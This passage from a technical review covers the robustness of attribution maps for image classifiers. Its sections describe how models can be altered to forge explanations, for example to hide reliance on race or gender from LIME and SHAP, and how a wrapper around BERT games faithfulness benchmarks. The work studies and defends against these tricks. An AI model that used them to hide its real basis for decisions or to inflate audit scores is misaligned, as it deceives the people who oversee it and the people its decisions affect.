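Training on explanation attacks took about six times as long per epoch as ordinary adversarial training, because each attack needs far more rounds and each round must compute the explanation map and differentiate it. Searching for good settings added about 15 hours for each network and attack goal, based on 30 trials of three epochs at 607 seconds per epoch. Reproducing the whole evaluation would take about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics cards, or nearly two years on a single card.

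ATEX was designed to avoid computing second derivatives, but it was the slowest method here because the researchers could not split the generation of its training images between the two cards.

TRADES and X-TRADES offer similar protection against dual attacks, but TRADES trained in a fraction of the time. X-TRADES had 1.6 points more accuracy on clean images and a steadier attribution map, while TRADES had 2.3 points more accuracy under attack. X-TRADES has a clearer advantage if the only threat is a prediction-preserving attack with a known target. The version trained on that attack had 88.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 79.8% for TRADES, and a fooling rate of 0.2%. But it has almost no protection against attacks on the prediction, so the defender has to know the attacker's goal.

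### How far the results reach

All attacks in the retest used PGD. The researchers tuned its step size and weighting for each model, but they did not design a new attack for each defence or check the results with a gradient-free search. If adversarial training masked the gradients that lead to harmful changes in the attribution map, every attack in the study could miss those changes. Gomes found little masking when he attacked the predictions of a PGD-trained network, but that result may not hold for its maps.

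The test was not fair to ATEX and CRC, because the researchers retuned neither method for Grad-CAM, on which neither had been evaluated before. They took the settings from the paper that introduced CRC. The CRC settings were for ResNet20, but as Noppel notes, the ATEX settings were available only for a different network, LeNet. Even so, both methods cut the fooling rate under the prediction-preserving attack with a square to less than 40%, far below the rates for X-PGD-AT, RAR and X-MART. CRC's results varied widely between the three networks, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

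The target map was an artificial square with sharp corners, whereas Grad-CAM maps are usually smooth. Noppel found that realistic targets are easier to forge on undefended networks. A prediction-preserving attack reduced the average distance to the square from 0.286 to 0.056. When the target was another image's map, the distance fell from 0.067 to less than 0.001. A low fooling rate for the square therefore doesn't rule out more plausible forgeries. The untargeted attacks provide some evidence against them, since they changed the maps of adversarially trained models by much less than 0.067 on average. However, an attacker may need only a small change to hide one suspicious region.

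The retest also used a single attribution method, a small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Hahnemann and colleagues limited the study because of the computing required. They expect their findings to hold for larger models and datasets, but did not test this.

The Imagenette comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues extends some of the evidence to larger photographs and vision transformers. Training without attacked maps also made gradient maps more robust there. But the comparison used weak adversarial training and a short attack, so the two studies do not establish which method would best protect gradient maps against a long, well-tuned attack.

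## When attributions are stable but misreport the model

The tests described so far compare attribution maps with each other, so a model can do well on them even if its maps have little to do with how it classifies inputs.

### Maps that never change

In the extreme case, a model gives every input the same map. RAR's penalty in the 2026 retest was *λD(h(x̃), h(x))*, the weighted distance between the attacked and clean maps. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that fixed maps satisfy this penalty perfectly. If *h(x)* is the same map *c* for every input, the penalty is *λD(c, c)* = 0, however strong the attack, and only the classification loss remains. Fixed maps also satisfy any other penalty that only compares a model's clean maps with its attacked ones.

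Such a model can still be an accurate classifier. Suppose the correct class depends only on whether the first of two features is positive, and the model computes these two class scores:

$$f_1(x)=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1),\qquad f_2(x)=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

For the input (3, 5), the scores are 5 and 2, so the model predicts class 1. For (−3, 5), they are 2 and 5, so it predicts class 2. Every prediction is correct. But the gradient of the winning score is (0, 1) for every input with a nonzero first feature, including these two. No attack can change the resulting map, which attributes the prediction entirely to the second feature even though that feature never affects the predicted class.

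The gradient accurately describes the winning score, but it misleads a user who wants to know why one class beat the other. The difference between the two scores is exactly *x₁*, so the gradient of that difference is (1, 0), which highlights the right feature.

Large networks can come close to this extreme. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained a ResNet50 so that its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the frame around each photograph, whatever the photograph showed. By their criterion, this worked for 97.3% of 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%, whereas the Imagenette model lost its accuracy when its sensitivity fell to zero.

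A stability penalty does not necessarily push training towards constant maps. It just does nothing to prevent them.

### Anchoring maps to the original model

One remedy, used by X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART, is to compare the new maps with those of the model before defensive training. Hahnemann and colleagues chose the original model's maps as the reference because maps drawn by people are rarely available and researchers disagree about whether a correct map exists. They also did not want to force a model to rely on the features a person would use.

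They propose two measures for the same purpose. With *h₀* for the original model's maps and *h* for the defended model's, these are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Distance from the original map:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(h(x),h_0(x))\big]\\
\text{Deviation:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(h(\tilde{x}),h_0(x))\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first measures how much training changed the attribution maps of clean images. The second also includes the effect of the attack. Suppose a pixel's score was 0.2 in the original model and is 0.5 in the defended one, with or without an attack. The change under attack is zero, but both new measures give a squared error of 0.09.

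Hahnemann and colleagues call the first measure "explanation fidelity", with lower values better. Despite its name, it does not test faithfulness, and it may not even detect a model that returns the same map for every image. Noppel's average squared difference between the maps of two random images was 0.067. For random pairs, this average is always twice the average squared distance from the mean map, so a model that returned the mean map for every image would score about 0.034. The best defended model in the main comparison scored 0.035. The estimate is rough because the 0.067 comes from a separate experiment, and it is not evidence that the defended models return constant maps. Checking for that would require comparing a defended model's maps for different images, which none of the retest's five measures does.

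Anchoring also did not clearly keep maps closer to the original. Among models trained on the dual attack with a square, the three anchored methods scored 0.037 to 0.041, while RAR, which has no anchor, scored 0.038.

The original map may itself be misleading. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square crossed by lines, which carries no information about it. The trained models were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of ordinarily trained models highlighted the square as well as the digit.

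An anchored regulariser would train a new model to keep highlighting the square. If defensive training instead removed the square from the map, the map's distance from the original would increase, so the improvement would count as damage.

### Forging maps by changing the model

Regularisers have much in common with attacks that alter a model to control its maps. Heo and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, trained a second model to reproduce the outputs of the first while its maps approached a chosen target. Here are the two attacks next to one of the defences, with *m* and *hᵗ* for the attacker's target maps and *f₀* for the original model:

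$$\begin{aligned}
\text{X-PGD-AT (defence):}\quad & \ell(\tilde{x},y)+\lambda\,D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h_0(x)\big)\\
\text{Heo and colleagues (attack):}\quad & \ell(x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(h(x),m\big)\\
\text{Anders and colleagues (attack):}\quad & \|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2+\gamma\,\|h(x)-h^t\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

Each loss has one term that preserves the model's performance and another that pulls its maps towards a reference. The defender trains on attacked images and uses the original model's maps as the reference, while the attacker trains on clean images and uses a misleading map. None of the three losses measures whether the map matches what the model relies on.

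Heo and colleagues altered three ImageNet networks to produce several kinds of false attribution map. Some maps hid the most important pixels, and others swapped the maps for two objects in the same picture, such as an elephant and a fire engine. Top-1 accuracy fell by about two percentage points. When they targeted layer-wise relevance propagation, the swap worked for about 95% of test images on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121. The manipulation often affected attribution methods they had not targeted, though not reliably. SmoothGrad's averaged maps were harder to fake, and faking them convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10%.

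They also altered an adversarially trained ResNet50 while continuing its adversarial training. Its Grad-CAM maps moved to the border of the image, but its accuracy on both clean and attacked images held up. A model can therefore have robust predictions but false maps.

Anders and colleagues explain why gradient maps can be forged so freely. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes the model's output along that surface but hardly constrains how the output changes in directions that lead off it. Most directions lead off the surface, and these dominate the gradient map. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier there is another with identical outputs on the data and almost any gradient map the attacker wants. If the surface has *d* dimensions and the input has *D*, the mean squared error between the map and the target is at most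 *d/D*, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For a surface of 30 dimensions among 3,072 colour values, this bound is about 0.01.

In one example, a bank decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes the decisions appear in the attribution map to depend only on income and taxes.

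The new map is correct in the sense that the score would change enormously if an applicant's taxes changed while their income stayed the same. But no such applicant exists, and gender still decides most real cases. Anders and colleagues propose removing every component of the map that points off the data surface, which gives the original and manipulated models the same map. For CIFAR-10, this took about 48 hours on four graphics cards because they first had to estimate the surface.

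In their experiments on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, they altered models so that the attribution maps resembled a picture of the number 42. The forged maps had a structural similarity to the picture of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered model produced forged maps with plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

### Hidden reliance in LIME and SHAP

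*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) attacks methods that don't use gradients. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial variations of an input, many of which look unlike real data. A model can therefore behave one way on real cases and another way on the queries that produce the explanation. This attack needs no explanation term in the loss, but it exploits much the same freedom as Anders and colleagues' attack, because the real data don't determine how the model behaves on other inputs.

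The researchers built classifiers that used only race or gender to decide real cases, so they knew the correct explanation in advance. The datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the table, an explanation counts as fooled if a harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of the ranking. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased one.

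| Data | Only feature used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased ones in every test case. Those built to fool SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions, so they are weaker evidence of hidden bias. SHAP was also harder to fool when the attacker used two harmless features instead of one. With two, the sensitive feature stopped being ranked most important in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Researchers still use this testbed, for example in *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence against the attack.

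### Forging a map by accident

Noppel and Wressnegger warn that well-meant training could also produce misleading maps. Some methods guide a model with correct explanations, for example by penalising it when its map highlights the background instead of the object, to stop it from relying on the background. But the loss resembles one used to manipulate maps deliberately, and training might change the map while the model goes on using the background. Noppel and Wressnegger do not test whether this happens. The same concern applies to anchored regularisers, which also pull maps towards a reference.

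Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested guided training of this kind on an artificial dataset where the task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also revealed the class, but the test images reversed this rule. The undefended model got every test image wrong, as a model relying on the box would. Two penalties on attributions outside the crosses moved the maps away from the box and improved performance on the test images by stopping the models from overfitting to it, although training was unstable.

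That relationship did not hold on real medical images, where the researchers used areas marked by experts to guide training. Several methods improved performance on data from a different distribution, but the models whose maps best matched the experts' markings did not reliably perform best. This is evidence against treating a corrected map as proof of corrected behaviour. It does not prove that the maps were false, because a model might generalise badly for reasons that have no location in the image.

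*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that using explanations as a training signal can produce the desired explanations without reliably changing the model's behaviour as intended.

### When a changed map is a true one

Defensive training may also change what a model relies on, in which case a faithful attribution map must change too. Suppose a classifier recognises cats by a faint texture in the background, which a perturbation of 8/255 can erase. Adversarial training makes the texture useless, so the model may learn to use the outline of the cat instead. Its new map should differ from the old one, and anchoring it to the old one would make it less faithful.

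The accuracy figures suggest that defences change more than the attribution map. Noppel and Wressnegger define a successful manipulation as one that leaves accuracy about the same or preserves the original predictions. The manipulations above mostly did so, whereas Hahnemann and colleagues report that the defences in the retest lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. But a model can change without its maps reflecting the change.

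To check whether an attribution map shows what the model relies on, a researcher needs evidence from a source other than the map. One way to get it is to plant a cue in the data, such as the box in Viviano and colleagues' images, and then remove or move the cue to see whether predictions depend on it. The researcher can then compare the result with the map.

| | Map highlights the cue | Map leaves the cue out |
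|---|---|---|
| Predictions depend on the cue | Faithful | Hidden reliance |
| Predictions do not depend on the cue | False alarm | Faithful |

Slack and colleagues' classifiers are cases of hidden reliance. Viviano and colleagues found a false alarm when they trained a model on images with everything outside the crosses scrambled, so that it could not learn about the box. The model classified test images well, but its maps still highlighted the box.

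Newer work uses planted cues differently. *GridVQA-X* (2026) trains one model to answer questions about images using the relevant objects and another to exploit a planted shortcut. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025), which also covers text and tabular data, adds a bright pixel to the corner of every test image from one class. Both papers evaluate explanation methods, not robust training.

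BlockMNIST provides such a test for ordinary adversarial training, the defence that protected Grad-CAM maps well in the retest. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained models used only the digit, as the ordinary models did, but unlike the ordinary models, their gradient maps also highlighted only the digit. Adversarial training therefore made the maps more faithful in this case.

Shah and colleagues attribute the false alarms to what they call feature leakage, in which a map highlights places that matter in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the maps of ordinary models no longer highlighted the square. They also analysed a simpler dataset with ten features, in which one of the first five carries the class signal and the other nine are zero. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that there is an optimal classifier whose gradient gives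 equal weight to all five positions, whichever one holds the signal. In experiments, an ordinarily trained network behaved this way, while the gradient of an adversarially trained one highlighted the right position.

The BlockMNIST test covers only false alarms, since neither kind of model relied on the square. To test for hidden reliance, a researcher would plant a cue that predicts the class, train a model that depends on it, and check whether defensive training removes the cue from the map while the predictions still depend on it. The BlockMNIST test also used a defence that ignores attribution maps. A penalty that acts directly on the maps has more opportunity to change them without changing what the model relies on, so the result may not carry over to RAR or X-TRADES.

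### Tests without a planted cue

On ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance what a model should rely on. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the most and least highlighted pixels. They kept only the top *k*% of pixels in every image, blanked out the rest, and trained a new model on the results. They did the same with the bottom *k*%. Their score, DiffROAR, is the difference between the two new models' accuracies:

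$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A good map should have a positive score, and a random one should average zero. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever *k* was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognising the object than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained models had positive scores, which rose with the perturbation budget used in training.

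This only indirectly supports the view that adversarial training can improve attribution maps. The new models show which pixels contain useful information about the class, but the original model might not have used that information.

Heo and colleagues tested the original and the manipulated DenseNet121, keeping each model fixed. They removed pixels in the original map's order of importance, the forged map's order or a random order, and recorded how quickly each model's output fell. If the manipulation had changed what the network relied on, the forged map's order should have lowered the manipulated network's output fastest. Instead, the original map's order was fastest on both networks, with almost identical curves, and the forged map's order was slower than random on both. The manipulation had changed the map but left the network's reliance on the original pixels largely intact.

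The same comparison would be informative for a defended model. If removing parts of the image in the new map's order lowered the model's output faster than removing them in the old map's order, the change in the map would probably be real. But such tests feed the model incomplete images, and its response to those can be misleading.

### Raising faithfulness scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can go. They studied text classifiers whose explanations highlight the most important words. The ERASER benchmark scores such explanations with two measures. Let *f* be the model's confidence in its original prediction, *x* the whole text, *e* the highlighted words and *x∖e* the remaining words. Then

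$$\begin{aligned}
\text{comprehensiveness}&=f(x)-f(x\setminus e)\\
\text{sufficiency}&=f(e)-f(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Comprehensiveness, *f(x) − f(x∖e)*, and sufficiency, defined here as *f(e) − f(x)*, are both meant to be high for a faithful explanation. Here *f* is the model's confidence in its original prediction, *x* is the full text and *e* is the highlighted words. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The two measures add up to *f(e) − f(x∖e)*, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

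The researchers put each model inside a wrapper that detects whether an input is a whole text, a set of highlighted words or the remainder. For whole texts, the wrapper returns the original model's output. For the other two kinds, it returns whatever confidence gives the best score. In the example, it would return a confidence of 0 for the remainder, raising comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7 without changing the prediction or the highlighted words.

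They tested this on five datasets with BERT, a language model, highlighting the top 10% of each text. The table shows the results for film reviews. The model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, was 92.4 throughout.

| Words highlighted by | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
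| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency on the film reviews could rise less because the model was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlighted words. After the change, randomly chosen words scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real method had previously, even though a random choice contains no information about the model.

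A natural fix is to train the evaluator on incomplete texts, so that they are no longer unusual to it. EVAL-X trains a separate model this way and checks whether it can predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues passed this check by highlighting the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data, without using the original model to find which words had mattered. Given 100 highlighted words, the evaluator was 92.4% accurate, while the original model was 92.5% accurate on whole texts.

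These were deliberate tricks performed on text. No regulariser described here contains a detector for incomplete inputs, but defensive training does change the model, including its response to blanked-out regions. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in its prediction for an image, and 50% confident without the highlighted pixels. If defensive training lowers the second figure to 30% and leaves the first unchanged, comprehensiveness rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even if the map is identical. A better faithfulness score after training therefore does not by itself show that the maps have become more faithful.

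This problem affects Heo and colleagues' deletion test less because the test compares several orders of removal, including a random one, on the same model. Retraining, as in DiffROAR, also makes incomplete images familiar, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Tests with planted cues can avoid incomplete inputs. In BlockMNIST, for example, replacing a 0 with a 1 produces another normal image from the dataset, so a detector like Hsia and colleagues' would have nothing unusual to detect.

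## Guarantees that hold for every attack within a budget

Where an attack can only give a lower bound on the worst-case damage to an attribution map, a *certificate* proves an upper bound: for a given model and image, no perturbation up to a stated size can change the map by more than a stated amount. With *M* and *W* again standing for the measured and worst-case damage, and *B* for the certified bound,

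$$M \le W \le B$$

Suppose an attack changes an attribution map by 0.05, and a certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget, even an adaptive one, can change it by more than 0.30. A better search might find an attack that changes the map by more than 0.05. A tighter proof might also lower the 0.30 bound, so a high bound doesn't show that the map is fragile. The curvature bound of Dombrowski and colleagues is a guarantee of this kind, but it requires a limit on the curvature at every point the attacker can reach.

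### Finding the region where a network is linear

The gradient map of a ReLU network stays exactly the same until one of the ReLUs switches on or off. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculate how far an image can move in any direction before a ReLU switches.

1. Run the image through the network and record the input *z_j* to each ReLU. Its sign shows whether the ReLU is on or off.
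2. Compute the gradient of each *z_j* with respect to the image, keeping every ReLU in its current state.
3. Divide the size of *z_j* by the length of its gradient. This is the distance to the nearest point where *z_j* would reach zero.
4. Take the smallest of these distances.

$$r=\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla z_j\|_2}$$

In the earlier one-input network, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) = |*x*|, the ReLUs receive *x* and −*x*. At *x* = 0.01, both inputs have size 0.01 and a slope of size 1, so the radius is 0.01. The network's slope is constant up to that distance and reverses just beyond it. The gradient attack described earlier missed this reversal.

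Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger linear regions, by penalising ReLU inputs that are close to zero or have steep gradients. The table shows radii for the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in MNIST. Each radius is an L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
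| Penalised | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| Penalised more strongly | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.435 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single grey level is a perturbation of L2 length 0.0039. For most images, the ordinary network's certificate doesn't cover even that change. The best median certificate in the table covers a change of about a quarter of a grey level in every pixel, whereas attacks on MNIST often have a budget of 0.3 per pixel, or up to 8.4 in L2 length.

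The certificate is strict because it requires the gradient map to stay identical, even though the map may change only slightly beyond the region's edge. Larger regions also have a disadvantage. In the network with 97% accuracy, similar-looking digits such as a 1 and a 7 sometimes fell in the same region, so the gradient of any given class score was the same for both images.

The method needs the gradient of every ReLU's input, which takes 785 parallel forward passes for an image of a digit. For colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, with about 270,000 values each, Lee and colleagues found that the certificates took too much computation, so they searched a sample of nearby images instead. In tests, their penalty lowered the median of the largest gradient change by 6%, but this does not guarantee a limit on the change for every attack.

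### Bounding the gradient with intervals

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) allow ReLUs to switch on or off, and they bound how much the gradient can change as a result. They replace each pixel value with an interval containing every value the attacker could choose. They then carry the intervals forwards through the network and back again, as in an ordinary gradient calculation, to get a range for each entry of the gradient.

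For |*x*| with inputs from −0.01 to 0.03, the slope of each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the network's slope lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct, but the interval method can give ranges that are too wide because it doesn't account for how quantities depend on each other. For example, it also gives −1 to 1 for ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), whose slope is always 0.

The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Wicker and colleagues also trained networks to have narrow ranges. Of the training methods they compared, only theirs produced certifiable networks on all six datasets, which ranged from financial records to colour medical images. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) bounds gradients with similar arithmetic, using up to four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass. Exact verification methods avoid the exaggeration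 but can be hard to scale, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes.

### Averaging maps over random noise

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) certifies a different map, made by averaging over many noisy copies of an image. The paper did not rely on ordinary adversarial training because it helped little in one experiment. Under a strong L2 attack on plain gradient maps of MNIST digits, adversarial training raised the overlap of the top quarter of pixels only from 57.3% to 58.5%, while training on attacked maps raised it above 80%. The protection that Hahnemann and colleagues found for Grad-CAM maps therefore may not extend to plain gradients.

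Let *h_i* be the score of feature *i*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The averaged score is

$$p_i(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[h_i(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation *σ* of 0.25, and features A and B have averaged scores of 0.8 and 0.3. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance *r*, every noisy copy moves by the same distance.

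The score for A is lowest when the scoring function gives 1 to copies that this move makes rarer and 0 to copies that it makes more common. The copies that become rarer lie on the side of the original image opposite the direction of the attack. The worst-case scoring function therefore gives 1 up to some threshold along that direction and 0 beyond it.

Only the noise along this direction matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution. Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*. For the average to be 0.8, the threshold must lie 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.25 × 0.842 = 0.21 ahead of the original image. After the attack, it is only 0.21 − *r* ahead. The same argument in reverse gives the highest possible score, so for every feature

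$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)\;\le\;p_i(x+\delta)\;\le\;\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

| Length of perturbation | Lowest possible score for A | Highest possible score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.17 | 0.564 | 0.562 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

A stays above B as long as its lowest possible score is at least B's highest. Solving for *r* gives

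$$r\le\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)=\frac{0.25}{2}\,(0.842+0.524)\approx 0.17$$

The derivation uses no property of the network, so it also holds for models with masked gradients. Beyond 0.17, A may still outrank B, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

The same comparison can guarantee how many of a map's top pixels stay at the top. Suppose it certifies that the 7th-highest pixel stays above the 13th-highest. Each of the top seven then stays above every pixel ranked 13th or lower, and at least seven of the original top ten must remain in the top ten. If fewer remained, at least four pixels would have entered from outside, including one originally ranked 14th or lower. But the original top seven all outrank that pixel, so they would be in the top ten too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than seven remained.

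### The cost of estimating an average

Nobody can compute the averaged scores of a deep network exactly, so the certifier estimates them from *q* random copies. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of values between 0 and 1. To make sure that all *n* features are within *c* of their true averages with probability *P*, Levine and colleagues use

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-P)\big)}{2q}}$$

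An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. With 50 copies, the number usually recommended for SmoothGrad, *c* is 0.395 at 95% confidence. If A's average of 0.8 and B's of 0.3 were estimates, A's true average could be as low as 0.405 and B's as high as 0.695, so there would be no certificate. With 8,192 copies, *c* falls to 0.031. A's average is then at least 0.769 and B's at most 0.331, which gives a radius of about 0.147 instead of 0.17.

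The 95% refers to the random copies, not to attacks. If the estimates are within their margins, the guarantee covers every perturbation up to the radius. However, it compares the estimated map of the original image with the exact average map of the attacked image, so a user who sees only an estimate of the attacked map must allow for a second sampling error.

Ordinary averaged gradients gave almost useless certificates on ImageNet, even with 8,192 noisy copies. Levine and colleagues therefore set the highest scores in each copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. An averaged score of 0.8 means the feature was among the highest in 80% of copies. This version produced useful certificates for a ResNet50 at a radius of 0.03.

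### Certificates for individual pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) extends the idea to single pixels. For each pixel, the method estimates how often it ranks in the top *K*% of the map across noisy copies of the image. If it does so in more than 75% of copies, with allowance for sampling error, the method certifies it as important. If it ranks outside the top *K*% in more than 75% of copies, the method certifies it as unimportant. Otherwise the method gives no guarantee.

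A certified pixel keeps its label as long as it gets that label in more than half of the noisy copies of the image. With noise of 0.15, this holds up to a radius of 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.10. The method requires only the attribution maps, so Anani and colleagues could apply it to 12 attribution methods. They used five ImageNet networks but only 100 photographs, because of the amount of computation required.

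| Work | What provably stays the same | Data and model | L2 radius | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The exact gradient map | MNIST, four-layer network | Median 0.0006 to 0.0297 | 785 forward passes |
| Levine and colleagues | A minimum number of the top 20% of values | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.03 | 8,192 noisy copies |
| Anani and colleagues | Whether a pixel is in the top *K*% | ImageNet, five networks | 0.10 | 100 noisy copies |

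Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, when computed at the level of input pixels, had almost no certifiable pixels on a ResNet18. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output, did much better.

Some maps had a high rate of certified pixels and scored well on a deletion test without identifying the relevant object. Anani and colleagues arranged photographs of four different classes in a grid and checked how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the photograph of the class they were explaining. When they computed gradient maps at the last layer of the ResNet18 instead of at the input, nearly every pixel was certifiable, but the maps located the right photograph no better than chance and had almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. Deleting the highlighted pixels still sharply reduced the network's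 confidence, probably because the deletions themselves created a disruptive pattern.

### Why an estimated bound is not a certificate

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, bound the change in a map by treating it as a linear function of the image over short distances. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the map's scores with respect to the image, their bound for L2 perturbations is

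$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\le \xi_{\max}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where *ξ*max is the largest singular value of *J*, the most that *J* can stretch any perturbation. They replace ReLUs with softplus, because *J* would otherwise miss the kinks, and the bound for |*x*| at 0.01 would be zero.

Maps are only approximately linear, so up to 6.2% of attacked Integrated Gradients maps exceeded the bound on digits and clothing, and at most 0.42% did on CIFAR-10. Wang and Kong then multiplied each bound by a correction factor, based on how much the map actually changed in the direction that *J* stretches most. No attacked map exceeded the corrected bound, but measuring the factor at one perturbation does not guarantee that the bound holds for others.

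The estimates can still help compare models. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1 per colour value, the estimated worst-case rotation of the map was 45 degrees for ordinary adversarial training and 35 degrees for TRADES with IGR. Attacks rotated the maps by an average of 27 and 23 degrees, respectively. The method becomes impractical for large images and modern networks because it needs second derivatives and their eigenvalues.

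Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, call the 2023 method approximate and propose a guarantee based on uniform noise. They average Integrated Gradients over a ball around the image. When an attacker moves the image, the old and new balls overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. Their lower bound on the cosine similarity of the two averaged maps is

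$$T=\frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2+M^2V^2}}$$

Here *M* limits the size of the map before averaging, and *V* is the volume belonging to only one of the balls, divided by the volume of one ball. For perturbations of length 0.5, the reported bounds ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST, depending on the model and the size of the ball, and from 0.26 to 0.30 on ImageNet. The method used 100,000 noisy copies by default, and certifying one photograph with a ResNet50 took about 15 seconds.

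But the formula is not a valid guarantee. It fails, for example, for the plain gradient of |*x*|. At *x* = 0.4, the slope is +1 for 90% of the inputs up to 0.5 away and −1 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.8. At *x* = −0.4, the average is −0.8. With *M* = 1 and *V* = 1.6, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45 on the cosine similarity, but the true value is −1. The formula gives the similarity for a change at right angles to the original map, and a change that points backwards lowers the similarity further. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 digit images for each setting and found no violation, but this test does not repair the proof.

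A similar problem arose earlier with predictions. The CLEVER score estimates how large a perturbation must be to change a model's prediction. It uses gradients at random points near an input to estimate the steepest slope in that area. A low slope estimate suggests that only a large perturbation could change the prediction.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that CLEVER fails when each input value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it enters the model. The rounding barely changes how the input looks and leaves the model just as vulnerable, but the model's output now changes in steps. CLEVER measures gradients at random points, which land on the flat parts between steps, where the gradient is zero, so it rates the model as extremely robust.

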